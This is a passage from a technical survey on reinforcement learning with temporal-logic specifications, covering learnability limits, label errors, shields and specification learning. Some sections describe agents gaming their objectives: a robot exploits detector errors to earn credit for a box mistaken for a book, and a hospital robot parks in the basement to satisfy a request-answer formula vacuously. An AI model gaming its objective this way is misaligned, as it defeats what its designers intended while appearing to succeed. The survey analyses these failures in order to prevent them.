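Discounting can also make a learned policy favour speed over reliability, as described earlier. Jackermeier and Abate prove a bound for an agent that discounts only its visits to accepting states and not the steps between them. If this agent maximizes its return exactly, its average probability of satisfying the training formulas is within

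2 · log(1/γ) · O

of the best possible. Here O is the largest expected number of accepting visits, under any policy, in runs that fail the formula. With γ = 0.998 and O = 10, the gap is at most four percentage points. For a task that ends at the accepting state, O is 0 and there is no gap.

The experiments discounted every step to encourage the agent to finish quickly, so the bound does not cover the policies tested.

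A network produces an action even for a task it cannot carry out, whereas LTL-Transfer declines a task when no option matches. A low value from V could serve as a similar warning, but V is also learned and may be wrong on the formulas that differ most from the training sequences.

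## What the guarantees assume

Many of the methods above come with a proof that a policy satisfies its formula, or that it keeps the risk of a violation below a limit. It is tempting to conclude that the robot is therefore safe. The conclusion needs three premises:

1. The agent had enough experience to learn what its actions do.
2. The labelling function reports what is true.
3. The formula says what its author meant.

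If a shield uses a hand-written model, its guarantee depends on that model being correct instead of on the first premise. It still depends on the other two premises, as much as the guarantee for any learned policy does.

### Learning from finite experience

Suppose a robot must satisfy G safe and has two actions. The first keeps it safe with probability 1 at every step, and the second with probability 0.9999. A robot that always takes the first action satisfies the formula with probability 1. If it always takes the second, its chance of still being safe is about 90% after 1,000 steps and 37% after 10,000, and tends to 0. A difference of 0.0001 in the probability of staying safe at each step therefore changes the probability of satisfying the formula from 1 to 0.

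To tell the actions apart, the robot has to see the second one fail. This takes 10,000 trials on average, and about 30,000 for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. If the action failed once in a million trials, the robot would need a hundred times as many. Since the robot doesn't know how rare a failure might be, no number of trials fixed in advance is sure to be enough.

Littman and colleagues used an example of this kind to argue that LTL is too sensitive to model errors for learning. An arbitrarily small error in one probability can turn the best policy for an LTL objective into the worst, whereas with discounted rewards, a nearly correct model of the environment yields a nearly optimal policy.

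Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, prove a general result about which formulas are learnable. A formula is learnable in their sense if a single algorithm meets two requirements in every finite environment. First, for any accuracy ε and failure probability δ the user chooses, the algorithm must return, with probability at least 1 − δ, a policy whose probability of satisfying the formula is within ε of the best possible. Second, the number of samples it needs may grow only polynomially with 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions, and may not depend on the transition probabilities, which the agent does not know.

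According to the theorem, an LTL formula is learnable if and only if it is finitary. A formula is finitary if, for some fixed number H, the first H labels of any trace determine whether the trace satisfies the formula. The finitary formulas are exactly those that are both safety and co-safety formulas.

| Requirement | Labels that always settle it | Learnable |
|---|---|---|
| safe ∧ X safe | 2 | yes |
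| reach the desk within 20 moves | 21 | yes |
| F desk | no fixed number, a slow robot may still arrive | no |
| G ¬water | no fixed number, a dry robot may still get wet | no |
| answer every request within five steps, forever | no fixed number, another request may follow | no |

The book-and-desk task is not learnable either, even if the episode ends at delivery, because nothing limits how long the delivery may take.

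The proof uses two environments that an agent cannot tell apart. In both, the agent starts in state g and has two actions, each of which leaves it in g with probability 1 − p. With probability p, one action leads to state h forever and the other leads to state q forever. The second environment swaps the two actions. If the task is F h, the right action succeeds with probability 1 and the wrong one with probability 0. Until the agent sees a move out of g, it can only guess which environment it is in. The number of samples it needs is therefore at least

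N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p).

For p = 0.0001 and δ = 5%, the bound is about 23,000. It grows without limit as p approaches 0, so no polynomial that leaves out p can be large enough for every p.

The same construction works for every formula that is not finitary. For example, a robot that stays on dry cells forever satisfies G ¬water, but a single wet step at any time would violate it. A robot that never visits the desk violates F desk, though it could satisfy the formula at any time with one visit. Yang and colleagues label the two environments so that staying in g repeats such a run, one exit leaves the formula's truth value unchanged, and the other reverses it.

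The proof also covers algorithms that can sample any action in any state, so the theorem still applies when the learner has a simulator that only produces samples.

The experiments included the two-discount method of Bozkurt and colleagues. As p fell from 0.1 to 0.001, the method needed far more samples to reach a 90% chance of returning a nearly optimal policy. This is consistent with their convergence proof, which guarantees the right policy in the long run but doesn't bound the number of samples needed.

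### Ways around the theorem

The theorem is a worst-case result about whether a single algorithm can work in every environment, including those where the decisive event is extremely rare. A guarantee is still possible for someone who knows more about the environment or accepts a weaker result.

**Known bounds on probabilities.** Suppose the user assumes that every possible transition has a probability of at least 1%. If the robot tries an action 299 times without a failure, it can conclude with 95% confidence that the action never fails, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 5%. But if the action actually fails once in 10,000 trials, which the assumption rules out, it has a 97% chance of passing this test, and the robot will then treat it as perfectly safe. The robust shields described earlier can rely on the same kind of bound.

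A guarantee can also rely on a bound on time. *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* (2023) adds a parameter called the ε-recurrence time, which concerns how quickly the agent can achieve the objective. With this parameter, the number of samples needed is finite for every LTL formula. Using this guarantee requires knowing the parameter or an upper bound on it, which is again knowledge about the environment.

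A formula that only requires the robot to stay safe for 1,000 steps is finitary, and the two actions satisfy it with probabilities of 100% and 90%. The required number of trials is then finite, but can still be large. To show with 95% confidence that the risk over 1,000 steps is at most 1%, the robot would need about 300,000 trials without a failure.

Options make it easy to set a horizon. "Reach the desk within τ steps without touching water" is finitary, so an agent can learn to a stated accuracy how well an option satisfies this specification. The whole task is finitary only if the number of options the meta-policy may run is also limited.

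**Operators that expire.** In the geometric LTL of Littman and colleagues, every temporal operator has a fixed probability of expiring at each step. Let this probability be e. The geometric version of G safe requires the robot to stay safe until the operator expires, which takes 1/e steps on average. If an action fails with probability f at each step, a robot that always takes it satisfies the formula with probability

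e(1 − f) / (e + f − ef).

| Failure probability f | Ordinary G safe | Geometric G safe, e = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.000001 | 0 | 0.9999 |
| 0.0001 | 0 | 0.990 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.497 |

An agent that mistakes f for 0 now overestimates its chance of success by at most f/e. Small errors in the model therefore cause only small errors in the value, a property ordinary LTL lacks. The automaton also stays small, because an operator that expires at random needs only a random transition, while a limit of exactly 100 steps would need about 100 states to count them.

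The formula is a weaker requirement, however. With e = 0.01, the robot has to stay safe for only 100 steps on average, so the action that fails once in 10,000 steps scores almost as well as the perfect one. A user who wants safety for years would have to choose a much smaller e, and the agent would again need many more samples. A geometric F desk also fails if it expires before the robot reaches the desk, so it favours fast routes, as a discount does.

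Yang and colleagues also list best-effort algorithms, which return a policy and the accuracy ε they achieved in the time available. This ε may be 1, a bound that every policy meets.

Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, argues that researchers have neglected discounted logics, which keep much of LTL's expressiveness and are learnable to a stated accuracy. As an example of a proof that the agent's experience doesn't support, the paper describes a warehouse robot that trains mostly in the main corridor and finds a shortcut it has rarely visited. The robot's learned model predicts that the shortcut is safe, and a proof based on the model leads to the same conclusion, but forklifts use the shortcut. Delgrange proposes that the verifier track how well the data cover each part of the model, so that it doesn't certify the shortcut. This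 is a research agenda, and Delgrange says that current ways of estimating a model's error are conservative and often assume a fixed data distribution.

### Errors in the labels

Most of the methods in the earlier sections rely on labels that describe the environment. Suppose a robot's detector misses water 2% of the time, with independent errors, and a shield uses the detector to check the next cell before each move. The shield's proof is still valid, but only for the labels the shield receives. Perfect labels would keep the robot out of the water, but with this detector each attempt to enter has a 2% chance of getting past the shield. A policy that makes one attempt per trip has a 64% chance of entering the water at least once in 50 trips, and an agent that makes 1,000 attempts during training will enter it about 20 times.

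A shield can use a map instead, but it then needs the robot's correct position. In the corridor with slippery steps, the shield allows a move to the right from cell 2 and blocks it from cell 3. If the robot is in cell 3 but its estimated position is cell 2, the shield allows it to move onto the steps.

The missed label also causes the stopping rules to fail. On the failing route across the delivery grid, the robot carries the book from B2 into the water at B3. Under the guard rule, the option should stop there, but if the detector misses the water, the label is ∅ and the option continues. The automaton stays in "book fetched" until the robot reaches the desk, then moves to "delivered". The separate test for success also passes, because the final label is {desk}. All three checks fail because they depend on the same labels.

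Other errors do different amounts of damage:

| Error | Effect on the automaton | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| misses water | stays in "book fetched" | the robot records a violation as a success |
| sees water on a dry cell | moves to "failed" for good | the robot gives up a good run |
| misses the book | stays in "nothing fetched" | the robot keeps looking |
| sees a book that isn't there | moves to "book fetched" | the robot delivers nothing and records a success |

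The automaton's state carries over between steps, so one wrong reading can have a permanent effect. Suppose the detector also reports water on 1% of dry cells. Over nine dry steps, the chance of at least one false alarm is 9%. If 5% of runs actually touch water once, only about 37% of the runs that end in "failed" contain a real violation.

Checking several times makes the shield less likely to miss water if the errors are independent. A shield that checks three times and blocks the move if any check detects water will then miss it only 8 times in a million, though it will also raise about three times as many false alarms. But if the detector misses a puddle because the water reflects the ceiling, all three checks will miss it.

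### Agents that exploit label errors

A detector's error rate on ordinary images may not apply when a learning agent uses it, because the agent chooses where to go and may be rewarded for the detector's mistakes. Suppose that from one angle the detector mistakes a brown box for a book 5% of the time. A robot that looks from that angle 60 times has a 95% chance of getting credit for a book. If the real book is farther away, looking at the box may earn a higher return than fetching the book.

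*Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL* (2022) tested simple ways of combining a reward machine with an uncertain label detector on illustrative examples and vision-based tasks. The agents tended to exploit errors in their models of the labels, which led to failed tasks and unsafe behaviour.

To address this, the paper has the agent estimate the state of the reward machine instead of each proposition. In the box example, the agent estimates whether the robot has picked up a book at any time so far. An estimator that uses the whole history can learn that 60 looks at the same box are hardly better evidence than one, while a program that treats each look as a new chance to advance the machine cannot. The method performed well in the tests without access to the true labels.

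*Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (2024) develops this into a general framework. It treats the task as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the agent sees only evidence about the state and acts on its beliefs. For example, an agent that is 70% sure it has the book might go back to check before walking to the desk. The framework's algorithms used the reward machine's structure to learn faster and earn more reward when labels were uncertain.

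Parac (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, goes further and learns the reward machine itself from noisy labels with a method called Prob-IRM. It searches for a machine that explains as many of the reliable label histories as possible, and alternates between improving the machine and improving the policy. Prob-IRM did about as well as methods given a handcrafted machine and better than recurrent neural networks that encoded the history directly. These results measure reward, however, and an agent can earn a high average reward while occasionally breaking a safety rule.

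### Shields for uncertain perception

A shield can also account for the detector's errors. Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, assume that the robot's movements are known and use labelled data to estimate a range for each of the detector's error rates. The shield keeps a set of beliefs about the robot's true state that is consistent with the observations so far. It allows an action only if the action meets a stated safety level for a fixed number of steps.

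More data narrows the ranges. If the detector missed water in two of 100 test images, an exact 95% interval for its miss rate runs from about 0.2% to 7%. With 20 misses in 1,000 images, it runs from about 1.2% to 3.1%. A shield designed using only the first range has to allow for a miss rate of up to about 7%, more than three times the 2% estimate.

The guarantee holds if the detector's true error rates lie within the estimated ranges. Sampling makes this likely only if the test images resemble what the robot will see. A detector tested in daylight may miss far more water at night, and testing it on more daytime images would not reveal this. In four case studies, the shield improved safety over earlier methods.

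*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) uses conformal prediction rather than requiring a precise model of how the robot perceives its surroundings. Conformal prediction replaces a classifier's single answer with a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. Suppose the set for the corridor robot's position contains cells 2 and 3. A cautious shield can still allow the robot to move left, because that move is safe in both cells.

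The paper proves that after an allowed action, there is very likely some policy that can keep the robot safe for a limited time. This local guarantee is weaker than a limit on the risk of the whole run. The shield can also leave the robot with no allowed action, for instance on a narrow bridge, where the robot may not know whether the water is to its left or its right. In the paper's case study, the shield made unsafe states less likely than a shield that assumed perfect perception.

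### A formula satisfied in the wrong way

Manganaris and colleagues remark that the phrase "behave as desired" is very ambiguous. A formula removes the ambiguity, but it may not express the intended meaning.

Suppose a hospital robot has to satisfy

G(request → F answer),

where "request" is true when the robot hears someone ask for help. The robot answers each request with probability 99%. If it hears 100 requests, its chance of answering all of them is 37%. If it parks in the basement, it hears no requests and satisfies the formula with certainty. Parking in the basement is therefore the optimal policy, and a proof that the policy satisfies the formula would be correct.

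Adding G F lobby, which requires the robot to keep returning to the lobby, helps only partly, because the robot can go there at night when nobody is around. A better fix is to make "request" true when a patient presses a call button, so that the robot cannot make requests disappear by moving away.

A more common problem is a formula that is correct but too coarse to guide learning. *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications* (Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma, 2025) presents AutoSpec, a program that addresses this problem for specifications written in SpectRL. This language combines "reach this region" and "stay within that region" using "then" and "or". Each specification becomes a graph in which the nodes are regions and each edge is the task of getting from one region to the next while staying in safe states. A policy for an edge is much like an option, with the first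 region as its initiation set and the second as its subgoal.

In one example, the agent has to cross nine rooms by way of a middle region, and one part of that region is a trap from which it cannot escape. An agent that enters the region at the trap has completed the first edge but can never complete the second. AutoSpec notices that the policy for an edge succeeds less often than the user requires, and tries four repairs in this order:

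1. shrink the target region to the part that the agent reached, and remove places where it ran into danger from the safe region;
2. add a waypoint between the two regions;
3. shrink the starting region to the part from which the agent succeeded;
4. add another route to the target through existing regions.

It keeps the first repair that raises the success rate above the user's threshold, then retrains the policies. In the nine rooms, it removed the trap from the middle region, so the first policy learned to enter that region at points from which the second could continue. It thus obtained the chaining condition for options from failed runs.

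Ambadkar and colleagues prove that every run that satisfies the refined specification also satisfies the original, so a repair cannot permit anything the user ruled out. But a repair may still permit unwanted runs that the original permitted, because AutoSpec evaluates repairs by how well the agent learns. For example, a repair that kept only the places where the hospital robot succeeds would still include the basement.

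### Asking which runs are acceptable

People who cannot write a formula may still be able to say whether a run was acceptable. Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, use such answers to find the formula. Their program lists every formula up to a certain size that agrees with the answers so far. It compares its current guess with another candidate, constructs a short trace on which the two disagree, and asks a teacher to accept or reject the trace. Either answer eliminates at least one of them. If no trace distinguishes the two, they are equivalent and the program drops the other candidate without asking.

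For example, the teacher wants every pickup to lead to a delivery before the next pickup:

G(pickup → X(¬pickup U deliver)).

The program's current candidate formula is G(pickup → F X deliver), which only requires a delivery at some later time. The program sends the teacher a trace with two pickups and then a delivery. The teacher rejects the trace, which eliminates the candidate. The program found the right formula after 16 labelled traces with a hint that a delivery should follow each pickup, and after 20 without the hint.

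In tests on 36 formulas, the program identified the target in all 180 runs when it compared its guess with all rivals. It needed about 16 labelled traces on average when any trace was possible, and between 12 and 13 when it asked only about traces that could occur in a given environment. These averages include an initial sample of ten traces.

The theorem behind these results assumes that the target formula is on the list and that the teacher answers correctly. In the tests, the teacher was a program with access to the target formula, and the learner had the formula's size to within one symbol. Roy and Huang leave tests with people and with incorrect answers for future work.

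Using hints to narrow the list of formulas can do harm, because an incorrect hint can remove the right formula. With correct hints, the program needed up to 16% fewer traces. With incorrect hints about the type of mistake, it identified the right formula in only 74 of 100 runs on unrestricted traces and 43 of 80 runs in the environments. Using hints only to decide which rival formula to try first was safe, because the right formula stayed on the list.

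Tests within an environment cannot distinguish formulas that accept the same possible runs there. In a taxi simulation, "eventually drop off the passenger" and "pick up the passenger, then drop them off" accept the same runs, since no drop-off can happen without a pickup. The program may return either formula. If someone then uses it in a different environment, as LTL-based methods encourage, the two formulas may accept different runs.

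Random tests of a finished formula would often miss such errors. If a formula agrees with the teacher on 60 random traces, it is wrong on at most 5% of traces from the same source, with 95% confidence. Roy and Huang applied this test to formulas from a version of their program that compares its guess with only three rivals at a time and can stop before it has ruled out the others. In the environments, testing on 60 traces exposed only 3 of 135 wrong formulas. The wrong formulas that passed even 300 tests disagreed with the right one on at most 0.2% of random runs. But a trained policy does not act at random and may spend all its time on the runs where a wrong formula gives it reward.

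The questions would not help the hospital robot either. A teacher would probably accept a trace in which the robot sits in the basement and no label is true, because the trace does not show that a patient was calling upstairs.

### Planning under several formulas

When the evidence fits more than one formula, the agent can plan for several at once. A robot may see a person place the dishes before the cutlery in every demonstration and still not know whether the order matters. *Planning with Uncertain Specifications (PUnS)* (Shah, Li and Shah, 2020) gives each possible formula φ a probability P(φ) and proposes four ways of scoring a run. In all four, a formula contributes +1 if the run satisfies it and −1 if not.

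Their example has two formulas, here with the propositions renamed to fit the delivery grid:

φ₁ = G ¬water ∧ F desk ∧ (¬desk U book), with probability 0.3

φ₂ = G ¬water ∧ F desk, with probability 0.7.

The table gives the scores of two dry runs, one straight to the desk and one to the book first.

| Criterion | Score | Straight to the desk | Book first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely | only the most probable formula counts | 1 | 1 |
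| Maximum coverage | sum over all formulas | 0 | 2 |
| Minimum regret | sum weighted by P(φ) | 0.4 | 1 |
| Chance constrained, δ = 10% | weighted sum over the most probable formulas that together reach 90% | 0.4 | 1 |

Fetching the book first is at least as good as going straight to the desk under every criterion, because it satisfies both formulas. The criteria lead to different choices once fetching the book is risky. Suppose the robot has a probability r of touching water on the way, which violates both formulas. Under minimum regret, the expected score of fetching the book is 1 − 2r, so the robot fetches it whenever r is below 30%. Under maximum coverage, it does so whenever r is below 50%. Under "most likely", it goes straight to the desk whenever r is above 0.

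Both formulas forbid water, so that rule is certain. Minimizing regret still lets the robot take up to a 30% risk of breaking it to satisfy an ordering rule that probably doesn't exist. A user who is sure of a prohibition would do better to enforce it separately, for example with a shield, and plan under uncertainty only for the rest of the task.

Shah and colleagues combine the formulas into a single reward machine, so ordinary learning methods apply. In the example, this machine needs only five states. They used the method to make a robot set a dinner table according to rules inferred from demonstrations. The method assumes that the labelling function is known and that one of the listed formulas is right.

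### Conditions on numbers and objects

A proposition is either true or false, so a task about distances, weights or product codes needs a program that turns them into propositions. Olivieri, Gianola and colleagues (2026), in *Do It for HER*, put these conditions into the formula itself. A warehouse robot that must pick up a certain light box might have the condition

(x − x₀)² + (y − y₀)² < r² ∧ id = "H123" ∧ weight < 10,

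where (x, y) is the robot's position and (x₀, y₀) is the box's. An SMT solver, a standard tool for deciding whether such conditions hold, evaluates it at each step. The solver takes the place of a handwritten labelling function, and a user can define a new task by writing a new formula.

The full logic can also compare a variable's value now with its value at the next step, as in "the battery never loses more than 5% in one step". No algorithm can decide for every formula in this logic whether it can be satisfied, so Olivieri and colleagues leave out comparisons between steps. In the remaining fragment, software can replace each numerical condition with a proposition and build an ordinary task automaton. The fragment therefore makes conditions easier to write and check, but doesn't let the automaton store any more information. To express the battery rule, a user would have to include the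 previous battery level in the state.

The numbers in the formula also make hindsight replay easier to use, which is difficult when the goal is hidden inside a labelling function. Olivieri and colleagues combined hindsight replay with the counterfactual updates used for reward machines and tested the combination on simulated parking tasks and a robot arm. On the hardest parking task, only the combination learned a successful policy.

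Writing the condition as a formula removes programming mistakes from the labelling function, but the solver still depends on accurate sensor readings. If the scale reads 8 kilograms for a 12-kilogram box, the solver will evaluate weight < 10 as true.
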